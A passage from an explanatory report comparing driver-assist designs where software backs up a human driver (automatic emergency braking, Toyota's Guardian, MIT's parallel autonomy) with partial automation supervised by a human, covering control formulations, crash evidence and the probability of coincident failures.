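# Software backing up drivers versus drivers backing up software: designs, crash evidence and lessons for overseeing AI

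## Two ways to share driving between a person and software

Most new cars have software that can brake or steer, and engineers can divide the driving between that software and a person in two opposite ways. The person can drive while the software stands by to prevent a crash, or the software can drive while the person watches it and stands by to take over. Both arrangements are on the road in large numbers, and there are crash records, insurance claims and experiments for each. Driving is therefore a useful case for anyone deciding how people should oversee AI systems elsewhere, because they also have to choose whether the person or the software does the work and which one catches the mistakes.

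Suppose first that a person is driving at 72 km/h when the car ahead suddenly stops. She nearly always sees the brake lights and stops, and the software does nothing. On the rare occasion when she is looking at the back seat, automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects the shrinking gap, sounds a warning and then brakes.

Now suppose that software is driving and she is watching it. It nearly always slows the car by itself, and she does nothing. On rare occasions it fails to detect the stopped car and doesn't brake. After perhaps half an hour in which the software braked every time, she has about two seconds to notice that it hasn't and press the pedal herself.

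The primary is the person or software that performs the task from moment to moment, and the backup is meant to act only when the primary errs. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is therefore a machine-backup design, and software supervised by a driver is a human-backup design. Either kind of backup can fail to correct a dangerous error by the primary, which is called a miss. A machine backup can also step in when there is no danger, which is called a false activation, or phantom braking among drivers.

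### How automatic emergency braking works

According to the Federal Register (2024), the US safety standard for AEB covers systems that brake when the driver has not, or that add braking force when the driver brakes too weakly. The system needs to know the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Radar measures both, and many systems also use a camera. In the prototype described in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the camera confirms what the radar has found before the car brakes. The time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. At 72 km/h (20 metres a second), a stationary car 40 metres ahead is two seconds away.

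Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a deliberately simple automatic emergency braking (AEB) system in simulation. It detects other road users, projects their paths and its own car's path five seconds ahead, and looks for a point where they meet. The system can brake only if the predicted collision persists for more than 0.3 seconds. It brakes moderately when the collision is less than 1.6 seconds away, and as hard as it can when it is less than 0.6 seconds away.

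Those two thresholds come from an early Mercedes system from 2009. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz PRE-SAFE® Brake* (2010) describes how the system responded to the driver. It gave a warning about two and a half seconds before impact. If the driver then braked, even lightly, the car supplied whatever force it needed to stop. If the driver did nothing, the car began partial braking about one and a half seconds before impact, and applied maximum braking only once the system had determined that a collision was unavoidable. The supplier Bosch's *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions* describes a similar sequence, with a short jerk of the brakes after the warning to get the driver's attention.

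A rough calculation shows how such a sequence can prevent a crash or make it much less severe. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), a study of cars that also receive radio messages from other vehicles, uses 4 m/s² for partial braking and 9 m/s² for full braking. With those figures, the early Mercedes warning and the simulated thresholds, the car in the example sounds its warning 50 metres from the stopped vehicle. A driver who takes a second to reach the pedal has 30 metres left and needs 22, so she stops in time. If she never reacts, partial braking starts at 32 metres and full braking at about 9, and the car hits the stopped vehicle at roughly 27 km/h instead of 72. This calculation ignores the time that brakes take to build up force.

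Software that backs up a driver doesn't brake earlier, when it could avoid the crash altogether, because the danger may go away by itself. The driver may be about to brake, or the other car may move off. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) therefore sets two conditions for its first stage of braking: the predicted crash point must lie within the car's stopping distance, and the time to collision must be below a ceiling, for example two seconds. The authors accept that at high speed this ceiling can make the braking come too late to avoid the crash.

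Speed makes the dilemma worse. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it must start braking at least *v*/2*a* seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. With full braking, that is 1.1 seconds at 72 km/h and 1.5 seconds at 100 km/h. At higher speeds, the system therefore has to act earlier, when its prediction is less certain.

A crude braking rule can cause many false activations. Betschinske and Peters ran the simulated system on drone recordings of ordinary traffic. It would never have braked in almost 36,000 km of highway driving, but in 602 km of driving at intersections it would have braked at least 169 times, or about once every 3.6 km, which no driver would tolerate. They designed the system to be simple rather than good, and a commercial AEB has to be far more selective. False activations are also hard to count because,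 as they point out, researchers have defined a necessary intervention in different ways. It has meant one the driver would have expected, one made when some measure of danger was high enough, or one without which a collision would have happened, so the same brake event can count as necessary under one definition but not another.

In the United States, carmakers and regulators are in dispute over automatic emergency braking (AEB). By the end of 2023, twenty carmakers had AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles, according to the Reuters story in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The federal standard requires more than many of those systems can do. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in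 darkness as well as daylight. In November 2026 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light. The carmakers' trade association, which has sued to block the standard, argues that cars built to meet it would behave erratically. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is real, given how early a system has to act at 100 km/h.

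Lane-keeping assistance, the steering counterpart of AEB, steers briefly when the car is about to leave its lane. For both systems, the designer must decide how strongly, how long and how often the machine may act against the driver's command, and whether the driver can cancel it. These choices make up the machine's override authority. In the radio-message study, the driver can overrule the partial stage, for instance by braking harder, and drivers of the early Mercedes could switch the whole system off.

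### How partial automation works

Partial automation combines two systems that run continuously. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver has chosen while the road is clear, and adjusts its speed to keep a set distance when there is a vehicle ahead. Lane centering takes the primary role in steering and keeps the car in the middle of the lane. It is easy to confuse with lane-keeping assistance, which acts as a backup by correcting a person who is steering.

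The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 2, software both steers and controls speed while the driver supervises at all times. At Level 4, software drives without human supervision, but only within set places and conditions, as a local driverless taxi does. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane-keeping assistance out of the levels because they intervene only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. A car at any level may have them, so a buyer can use the level to judge how much of the driving the software takes over, but not how well it protects a person who is driving.

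SAE's terms also differ from the ones used here. SAE says the person in a Level 2 car is still "driving", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, because it assigns roles by design. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control (ACC) is on therefore keeps the role of driver even while neglecting it. This is a reasonable way to settle responsibility, but it describes what the person is supposed to do. This report assigns roles by who is working the controls from moment to moment, which makes the software primary and the person the backup.

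Backing up software is a demanding job for a driver. Gill Pratt, who led the Toyota Research Institute, explained why in a January 2017 interview with Ackerman, *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*. If software needs help once every 200,000 miles, someone who changes cars every 100,000 miles would face an emergency once in every two cars, after years without one. By this argument, the better the software, the less prepared the driver is to take over. Pratt thought that having software back up the driver suited both, because machines stay vigilant, people are good at reading other road users, and a machine backup has to handle only the worst cases.

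Pratt's argument is plausible, but he offered no measurements for it. Part of it could also support the opposite conclusion, because a driver who trusts her AEB might also look away more often. Experiments and crash records are needed to show whether she does, and by how much.

### Toyota's Guardian and Chauffeur

Pratt described the choice to Ackerman as a question of who should guard whom, and Toyota pursued two answers. In 2017 the Toyota Research Institute demonstrated both on a closed course, in one research car that used the same sensors and software for each. In Guardian mode a person drove and the software protected her, while in Chauffeur mode the software drove.

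Guardian is meant to do much more than AEB. According to the company's white paper, Toyota (2020), it is intended to accelerate and change lanes as well as brake, and to blend its commands with the driver's instead of taking full control. The white paper places AEB at the modest end of the same spectrum. At the far end is the goal of a human-driven car that would never be responsible for causing a crash. These are a developer's aims for a research system. Evidence of what machine backup does on public roads has to come from AEB and related systems.

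At the CES trade show in 2019, the Toyota Research Institute described Chauffeur as full autonomy, with the human "essentially removed from the driving equation", either everywhere or within a restricted set of conditions. The white paper likewise specifies a car that drives "without human oversight or fallback responsibility". Because the software does the driving, readers can easily mistake Chauffeur for the partial automation that people can buy, and "Guardian versus Chauffeur" for machine backup versus human backup. Toyota's supervised Level 2 system for highways had a separate name, Teammate, and MarkLines' *Toyota Automated Driving* (2018) lists it on a separate development schedule.

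Toyota itself has not always distinguished between the two. The white paper lists "vigilance decrement", the difficulty people have in staying attentive while they monitor for rare events, among the challenges facing Chauffeur, although nobody would monitor a finished Chauffeur. The difficulty arises in Level 2 cars and in driverless cars still being tested, which usually carry a person to watch the software. In 2018, an Uber test car with a backup driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* names lack of stimulation as one apparent factor in the crash.

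So there are three arrangements to compare:

| Arrangement | Primary | Backup | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-backup design | Person | Software | AEB, lane-keeping assistance, Guardian |
| Human-backup design | Software | Person | ACC with lane centering (Level 2), driverless cars in testing |
| Driverless operation | Software | No person at the wheel | Level 4 taxis, Chauffeur as Toyota intended it |

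Driverless cars can have a backup too. Toyota also planned to use Guardian as a second layer of protection behind other companies' self-driving software. Driverless operation should be kept separate from supervised driving because we would learn little about whether people make good supervisors from a good safety record for driverless taxis, or about driverless cars from a poor record for supervised ones.

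### How drivers use these systems, and what that does to the evidence

Most drivers with crash-avoidance features such as AEB leave them on all the time, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body that US insurers fund. But drivers have to switch on partial automation each time they use it, mainly on highways, and most use it only occasionally.

This makes the effect of AEB easier to detect than that of partial automation in any comparison of cars' overall crash records. AEB is active on nearly every mile, so its effect shows up across a car's entire record. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver uses partial automation for a tenth of her driving and that it prevents half of the crashes she would have had in that tenth. If her crashes are spread evenly over her driving, her total falls by only 5%. A change that small is hard to distinguish from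 the effects of differences between drivers, roads and models, so researchers could miss a real benefit or a real harm.

The other complication is that cars with partial automation usually also have AEB. When the software in such a car fails to slow for a stopped vehicle, the driver is the backup, and AEB may be a second backup if she doesn't brake. A low crash rate for these cars could therefore be due largely to AEB rather than to the driver's supervision. Comparing them with cars that have neither system credits partial automation with AEB's effect, so it is fairer to compare them with cars that have AEB but no partial automation.

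Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this difficulty. We can use probability theory to calculate how often driver and software will fail together, given how correlated their errors are. Experiments in simulators and on test tracks can put drivers in either role and time their reactions, which shows how supervising affects attention. Police crash records can show whether cars with AEB and lane systems crash less than similar cars without them, and insurance claims can help show whether partial automation adds any further benefit. Neither source normally records whether partial automation was on at the time, so studying what happens while it is running requires driving records and crash reports that do. Accident investigations cannot supply rates, but they can reconstruct how a machine wrongly overrode a person. Outside driving, breast-screening trials have tried AI as both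 second reader and first reader of the scans, and can test whether the order matters for finding cancers. Studies of people working with machines that outperform them bear on whether the person should stay primary once the machine is better at the job, a question that is only beginning to arise with cars.

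## How Guardian and parallel autonomy blend the driver's commands with the machine's

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervenes only when a crash is close, and only by braking. Engineers at Toyota and MIT have tried to build a backup that also steers and accelerates, and that starts making small corrections several seconds before a crash. It has to combine its commands with those of a person who is still driving.

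### Toyota's blended envelope control

Toyota calls its method blended envelope control. At CES in 2019, the Toyota Research Institute compared it to the controls of a modern fighter jet. The pilot flies the jet through a computer, which works out what the pilot intends from the movements of the stick and adjusts the control surfaces thousands of times a second to keep the jet stable and within its safety envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely.

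A car's envelope is much harder to compute, as Toyota acknowledged. It depends partly on vehicle dynamics, such as how sharply the car can turn before it skids. It also depends on how well the software perceives nearby objects and people and predicts how they will move. A lane change that was safe a second ago becomes dangerous when a motorcycle moves into the gap, although nothing about the car has changed. The software can therefore only estimate the edge of the envelope and must keep updating that estimate.

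Gill Pratt described how this blending should feel in a speech, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (Toyota Research Institute, 2019). Most of the time, the driver would feel completely in control. As she neared the limits of safe driving, the machine would start nudging her back into a safe corridor. Pratt stressed that control would pass gradually between driver and machine rather than switching on and off.

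Other researchers have switched between the person's commands and the software's instead of blending them. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) divides shared-control methods into switching and blending, and describes blending as the dominant approach. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a switching method, the software estimates the value of the person's action and of its own, then carries out one of them. With switching, it is always clear whose command the machine is following, but the change from one to the other can be abrupt.

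The simplest way to blend the driver's and the machine's commands is to average them, giving the machine's more weight as the danger grows. But this can cause a crash. If the driver steers left around a box in the road while the software plans to pass it on the right, the average sends the car straight into the box. A safer method is to start from the driver's command and find the smallest change that would make it safe.

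### Parallel autonomy as an optimisation

A group at MIT, with funding from the Toyota Research Institute, expressed that idea mathematically. They called it parallel autonomy because the software runs alongside the driver the whole time instead of taking turns with her. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues) requires the commands that reach the car to be as close as possible to the driver's and the probability of a collision to stay below a set limit. *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) develops the method further.

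The software divides the next nine seconds into 50 short steps and looks for the series of commands *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on that will

minimise *J*ₕ + *J*ₜ

subject to three conditions at every step *k*:

- *z*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*z*ₖ, *u*ₖ)
- *B*(*z*ₖ) ∩ *O* = ∅
- P(collision with vehicle *i* at step *k*) < *ε*, for every nearby vehicle *i*

*z*ₖ is the state of the car at step *k* (its position, heading, speed and steering angle). The function *f* models how the car moves, so the first condition rules out anything the car can't physically do. *B*(*z*ₖ) is the ground the car covers, and *O* is everything fixed that it must not touch, including the ground beyond the edge of the road. The symbol ∅ is the empty set, so the two must not overlap. In the last condition, *ε* is the accepted risk of collision. The car must stay outside an ellipse that the software draws around each nearby vehicle and enlarges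 for later steps, because predictions get worse with time.

The term *J*ₕ measures how far the planned command departs from the driver's. If she is asking for acceleration *a*ₕ and steering angle *δ*ₕ, and the software plans *a* and *δ*, then with the published weights

*J*ₕ = (*a* − *a*ₕ)² + 2(*δ* − *δ*ₕ)²

The other term, *J*ₜ, measures the quality of the path, rewarding progress along the road and penalising harsh inputs and straying from the middle of the lane. This term produces the nudge. The group wanted the system to push gently before a situation became critical, to avoid startling the driver and reduce the need for a violent correction later.

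The driver's next commands are unknown, so the software plans as if she will keep giving her current one, and gives that assumption less weight at each later step. The weight starts high but falls to a tenth of its initial value within half a second. The published weights imply that *J*ₕ outweighs *J*ₜ for about the first 1.3 seconds of the plan. The software sends only the plan's first command to the car, then reads the sensors again and makes a new plan, at least ten times a second.

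The limit *ε* applies to each vehicle at each step, so it does not cap the risk of the plan as a whole. With four vehicles nearby, the plan would contain 200 separate checks, so an *ε* of 0.1% would allow a total risk of up to 20%. The real figure would be far lower, because the same prediction error tends to affect many steps at once and the software keeps replanning, but the formula doesn't give that figure.

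"As close as possible to the driver's command" also depends on how the designer weighs steering against braking. If the weights above apply to radians and metres per second squared, the units in the group's graphs, then the planner penalises turning the front wheels by 0.1 radian as much as changing the acceleration by 0.14 m/s². A driver would hardly notice that change in acceleration, but at 72 km/h the change in steering would need more grip than the tyres have. Separate limits on cornering prevent the planner from steering that sharply at that speed, but the designer still has to decide what counts as a small intervention.

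### A simpler version, with numbers

Engineers can get much of the same behaviour from a control barrier function, which needs no nine-second plan. They define a quantity *h* that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The software then picks the command *u* closest to the driver's command *u*ₕ:

minimise (*u* − *u*ₕ)² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The left side of the condition, d*h*/d*t*, is how fast the safety margin is changing. The constant *γ* sets how quickly the driver may use up the margin. When *h* is large, the driver can do almost anything. As *h* approaches zero, the condition allows only commands that shrink the margin very slowly, and at zero it allows none that shrink it.

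Suppose that a driver is travelling at 90 km/h with another car beside her in the left lane. She hasn't seen it, and she steers so that her car drifts left at 0.7 metres a second. The system must keep at least half a metre between the two cars, so *h* is the sideways gap minus 0.5 metres. The gap shrinks at the speed of the drift, *v*, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *γh*. With *γ* set to 1 per second, this is what happens as she gets closer:

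| Gap between the cars | Margin *h* | Fastest drift allowed | Driver's command | Drift the system permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s (no change) |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s (no change) |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0 m/s |

The system does nothing until the gap narrows to 1.2 metres. At 1.0 metre it reduces her drift by 0.2 metres a second, the smallest correction that meets the condition. At this speed, that means turning the car by less than half a degree. If she keeps steering left, the correction grows smoothly and the gap approaches half a metre but never reaches it. This is the gradual blend that Pratt described, although at the half-metre limit the machine overrides her completely, however hard she steers.

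The designer's choice of *γ* strongly affects how early the system intervenes. At 0.5 per second, it would start to resist at a gap of 1.9 metres, when many drivers would still think they had plenty of room. At 2 per second, it would not start until the gap was 0.85 metres and would then have to act much faster.

The limit also depends on how the software predicts the other car will move. If that car is drifting towards her at 0.2 metres a second, the fastest drift she is allowed at a gap of one metre falls from 0.5 to 0.3 metres a second. If the software predicts a drift that doesn't happen, she will feel resistance for no reason, which is a mild false activation.

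In the example, the driver sets sideways speed directly. A real car takes time to change direction, so a usable *h* has to allow for that. A barrier function also uses only the current margin and how fast it is changing, whereas a nine-second plan can slow the car, let the other vehicle pass and then allow the lane change the driver wanted. Planning takes more computation, because the MIT planner has to solve for almost 400 variables each time. Schwarting and colleagues mention a barrier function that other researchers had used for the narrower task of avoiding pedestrians at low speed.

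### What the researchers demonstrated

MIT engineers had worked on shared control for several years before parallel autonomy. Anderson and colleagues had published on the subject by 2010 and described an "intelligent co-pilot" in 2013. According to *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019), the co-pilot mapped the free space around the vehicle and left the driver in full control as long as her commands kept the vehicle inside that space. It corrected only the steering. Anderson's group demonstrated their approach on an all-terrain vehicle, according to *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform* (Naser, Dorhout and colleagues).

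Parallel autonomy extended this to busy streets, though only in simulation. Schwarting and colleagues had people drive with a real steering wheel and pedals, and deliberately fed the system unsafe commands. There were no collisions in 50 randomly generated scenarios with a left turn across traffic, or in the 100 they ran for the later paper. When an aggressive driver tried to pull out in front of passing cars, the system stopped the car, waited for a gap and then let the driver merge.

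They also measured how much the system interfered, by averaging the changes to acceleration and steering, each as a percentage of its full range. The software adapted to the person driving, at least in two drives through the same scenario. Interference averaged 23% and peaked at 71% for the aggressive driver, compared with 3% and 16% for a calm driver. At one point the calm driver waited at the junction longer than necessary, and the system didn't push the car forward.

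A hundred scenarios without a collision is encouraging but doesn't establish a low failure rate, because a system that failed in 3% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 100. The simulation also gave the software the exact position of its own car and the road, and supplied predictions of the other traffic. In real cars, this information is the most likely to be wrong. When the group used their more detailed model of the car among moving traffic, the software sometimes found no solution, so they left those cases out.

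The tests on a real car were much more modest. Naser and colleagues converted a 2015 Toyota Prius so that a computer could read the driver's inputs and replace them. They used a simple switch rather than the full optimisation. If the driver exceeded a calculated safe speed, or turned the wheel too far from the recommended angle, the computer took over until the car was back within limits. In the speed test they plotted, the car was moving at roughly 3 metres a second (about 11 km/h) on a closed track. Control switched back and forth often enough that they planned to add a filter to reduce takeovers. They left the more advanced controller and user studies for later.

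Naser and colleagues argue that a system like this should be no worse than the driver alone, because it can do nothing whenever its confidence is low. But this holds only if the software can detect its own uncertainty. Software that detects a nonexistent obstacle with high confidence will intervene and can cause a crash. The argument also assumes that people drive the same way with or without the system.

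Broad and colleagues have some evidence on that assumption. They built a similar system that tested about 10,000 possible commands at a time, threw out the ones that led to trouble and used the remaining one closest to the person's. Twenty people tried it on a simulated race car and a simulated balancing robot, making ten attempts at each with help and ten without. With help, they stayed safe significantly more often and lasted significantly longer, although it made less difference with the race car than with the robot. Participants liked the help and did not find it frustrating.

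But the researchers also noticed that drivers with the system's help deliberately went to the edge of safety and sometimes tried to defeat it, while drivers without it were more cautious. They did not measure this, and a simulated crash hurts no one, but it is still a reason to doubt that a driver with a guardian will drive as carefully as one without.

Toyota's demonstrations used full-size cars on closed courses. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur* describes tests from 2017. In one, a driver closed his eyes as the car approached a bend, and Guardian steered to keep it in its lane. In another, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing debris in the road, and Guardian took over the steering until the driver could take it back. This was closer to switching control than to the blending Toyota described two years later.

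The 2019 demonstrations were more ambitious. In one, a car emerged from behind a row of parked vehicles, too late for any approaching car to stop in its lane. Guardian warned the driver, moved briefly into the next lane and returned before it reached another obstruction. A second test re-created a three-car collision on a California motorway, which one of Toyota's test cars had recorded while a person was driving with its automation switched off. Engineers staged the crash on a track with a soft dummy vehicle, and Guardian accelerated the car out of danger. Toyota also showed a slalom course. Pratt claimed that a driver with Guardian on would never hit a cone there "no matter what input you give".

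These tests show that the system can carry out manoeuvres that AEB can't, but not how often it would do so in an unrehearsed crash. The engineers already knew what was going to happen in the motorway crash and had used the data to develop the software's response. Staged emergencies also can't reveal the rate of false activations, because they always contain a real danger. That rate matters even more for Guardian than for AEB, since swerving into another lane for no reason could be worse than braking for no reason. It would also be harder to measure, because a system that blends commands continuously may produce thousands of slight corrections instead of a few distinct braking events.

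### Intent, prediction and resistance

The MIT planner and Broad's system both assume that the driver will keep doing what she is doing now, but often she won't. Someone turning into a narrow driveway may briefly steer towards a wall before straightening up. Broad and colleagues concede that their system sometimes rejects a command that the person was about to correct and that would therefore have been safe.

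Several groups have tried to predict the driver's intentions instead. *CARPAL* (2020) describes software that forecasts several paths the driver might take, estimates how far to trust the forecasts and then decides whether to intervene. In realistic scenarios modified to be riskier, it was better than simpler methods at intervening when necessary and at holding back otherwise. *Dreaming to Assist* (2024) addresses the box-in-the-road problem in simulated or high-speed racing. Its software infers whether the driver means to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and then helps with that choice. Better predictions should reduce needless resistance to the driver, but a system that acts on a wrong prediction can help the driver do something she never intended.

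Other road users are harder still to predict. Schwarting and colleagues note that speed and direction can forecast a vehicle's path for less than a second or so, after which the path depends on what its driver wants. Their software planned to merge in front of an oncoming car when they left this uncertainty out, but not when they included it. If the ellipses around other vehicles grow too large, however, there is nowhere left to drive. The group therefore limited how far the uncertainty could grow, especially sideways, reasoning that cars usually stay in their lanes. This is reasonable in ordinary traffic, but it means that the software underestimates the uncertainty most when a driver suddenly swerves.

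How drivers react to being corrected probably depends on whether they still get where they want to go. Schwarting and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers accepted a surprising amount of intervention as long as it served their own goals. But Broad and colleagues point out that people using shared control often feel they are fighting the machine. Telling the driver why the wheel is resisting might help. *Continuous Visual Feedback of Risk for Haptic Lateral Assistance* (2023), supported by the Toyota Research Institute, combined a continuous display of risk with forces the driver can feel in the steering.

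A Toyota representative told Mobility Engineering Technology that people quickly start to over-trust automation, and that Guardian would keep the driver engaged all the time. But drivers who trust Guardian to back them up might look away more often, as they might with AEB.

### What became of Guardian

Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Guardian was due on the road in the early 2020s and that Toyota would offer it to rival carmakers. This doesn't seem to have happened, as Toyota's Irish website still described Guardian as in development in September 2026. 24 Chasa's *Toyota представи система да подпомагане на шофьора, вдъхновена от изтребителите*, a Bulgarian news report, presents Guardian as a new system unveiled at CES, but it is weak evidence of a launch because its account of fighter jets and safe corridors closely matches the 2019 presentation.

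Toyota sells narrower systems that back up a driver. Computer Weekly's *CES 2026* (2026) describes two on the new RAV4. One slows the car and guides it to a safe place if the driver becomes incapacitated. The other restrains acceleration when it detects that the driver has pressed the accelerator too hard or by accident, even if there is no obstacle ahead. Both override or replace the driver's commands for safety, as Guardian would, but neither is called Guardian or continuously blends the driver's steering, braking and acceleration with its own.

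In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a team that included Toyota Research Institute staff used shared control through the steering wheel to teach people advanced driving skills. Drivers who learned these skills would need the backup less.

Toyota's main announced product for private cars instead has the driver back up the software. *Toyota готовит «почти автопилот» для серийных машин к 2028 году* (2026), a Russian news report, says the company plans to introduce a more capable form of partial automation in 2028 and extend it to more models from 2030. Toyota calls it "Level 2++", which is not an SAE category, and the driver will still have to supervise it. Clubic's *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028* adds that fixed rules written by engineers will be able to block unexpected behaviour by the AI, so the software will have a machine backup as well as a human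 one. Toyota is also pursuing driverless operation with Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. *Toyota and Waymo advance autonomous driving collaboration* (Leggett, 2026) reported in October that the two had announced their next steps.

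## What probability theory says about a driver and software backing each other up

A crash that a backup could have prevented happens only when the primary makes a dangerous error and the backup misses it. Engineers who build duplicate safety systems for reactors and aircraft have studied such double failures for decades, and much of their work also applies to a driver and her car.

### Errors multiplied by misses

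Let *e* be the number of dangerous errors the primary makes per million miles, and *m* the chance that the backup misses, given that such an error has just happened. Then

crash rate = *e* × *m*

If a driver makes four dangerous errors per million miles and AEB misses a quarter of them, she crashes once per million miles. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, do a similar calculation for self-driving cars in testing. They multiply how often the software fails by how often the person supervising it doesn't rescue the situation. This calculation leaves out crashes that the backup causes, for instance by braking for no reason.

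It also gives a way to estimate *m* for AEB. Without AEB the crash rate would be *e*, and with it the rate is *e* × *m*, so AEB prevents a share 1 − *m* of crashes. In MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, cars with pedestrian AEB had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars. If the drivers were otherwise alike, AEB failed to prevent about 91% of those crashes (*m* ≈ 0.91), though it may have made some less severe.

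### Why average failure rates can't simply be multiplied

It is tempting to take AEB's average failure rate over all situations and use it as *m*. But the backup is needed only when the primary has failed, and those situations are not typical. Here is an invented example in which the vehicle ahead stops suddenly, sometimes with the sun low behind it:

| Conditions | Share of sudden stops | Driver fails | AEB fails | Both fail |
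| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 95% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Low sun | 5% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 1.95% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the driver's average failure rate by AEB's gives a 0.26% chance that both will fail in a sudden stop. The true figure is more than three times as high because low sun affects both of them. It is present in only a twentieth of the stops but half of the driver's errors, and it also blinds the camera. AEB therefore fails in 46% of the stops where the driver errs, compared with 13.5% of all sudden stops.

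The general result comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped that if separate teams wrote two versions of a program, the versions would fail independently, so that two programs that each failed once in a thousand times would fail together only once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why this hope was mistaken. In their model, each input *x* has a difficulty *θ*(*x*), the chance that a randomly chosen program will fail on it. Two programs written without any contact both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs that might come up, this becomes

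P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The first term on the right is what we get by multiplying the averages. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so the programs will fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if the teams never communicated.

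Multiplying two programs' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a contrived example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a 0.0034% chance that two such programs fail together, but the real figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Once the first program has failed, the second has a 64% chance of failing on the same input, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input was a hard one.

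A driver and a radar are less alike than two programmers. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover such differences in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by letting each method have its own difficulties:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*ₐ] E[*θ*ᵦ] + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the situations that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and then the pair does better than multiplication predicts. For a driver and AEB, the sign depends on why she errs. If she mostly errs by looking away on clear days, AEB works best when she needs it, but if she mostly errs in glare or darkness, it may work worst then. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so engineers have to measure how often the driver and AEB fail together.

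A backup can greatly improve reliability even when its errors are correlated with the primary's. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Yet systems of three versions that needed two to agree were, on average, about ten times more reliable than single versions. In another experiment, a backup program masked about 70% of the primary program's failures, so *m* was about 0.3.

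Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same reasoning to a person and a machine. A computer marks suspicious features on breast X-rays, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the patient. The reader's chance of overlooking a cancer is

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | computer succeeds) × P(computer succeeds) + P(reader fails | computer fails) × P(computer fails)

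Their figures are illustrative, but they considered the orders of magnitude realistic. In easy cases, which make up 90% of the cancers, the reader overlooks 14% when the computer marks the right feature and 18% when it doesn't. In difficult cases, the reader overlooks 40% and 90%. Overall, the reader overlooks 18.9% of cancers. If engineers cut the computer's failures tenfold in the easy cases, the overall rate falls only to 18.7%. If they do so in the difficult cases, it falls to 17.1%, although those cases are one-ninth as common.

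So an engineer improving a backup should work on the cases that the primary gets wrong, even if other work would raise the backup's average performance more. For AEB, that could mean improving its detection of pedestrians at night before its already good detection of traffic queues in daylight. AEB does have an advantage over the X-ray computer, because its braking works even if the driver doesn't respond to its warnings.

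### How better software could lead to more crashes

The argument for machine backup rests on a proposed asymmetry. When a person drives with AEB as backup, the crash rate is her error rate times AEB's chance of a miss. That chance does not depend on how good a driver she is, because AEB checks the road ahead the same way whether her last mistake was a minute or ten years ago. If she makes half as many errors of every kind, she therefore has half as many crashes.

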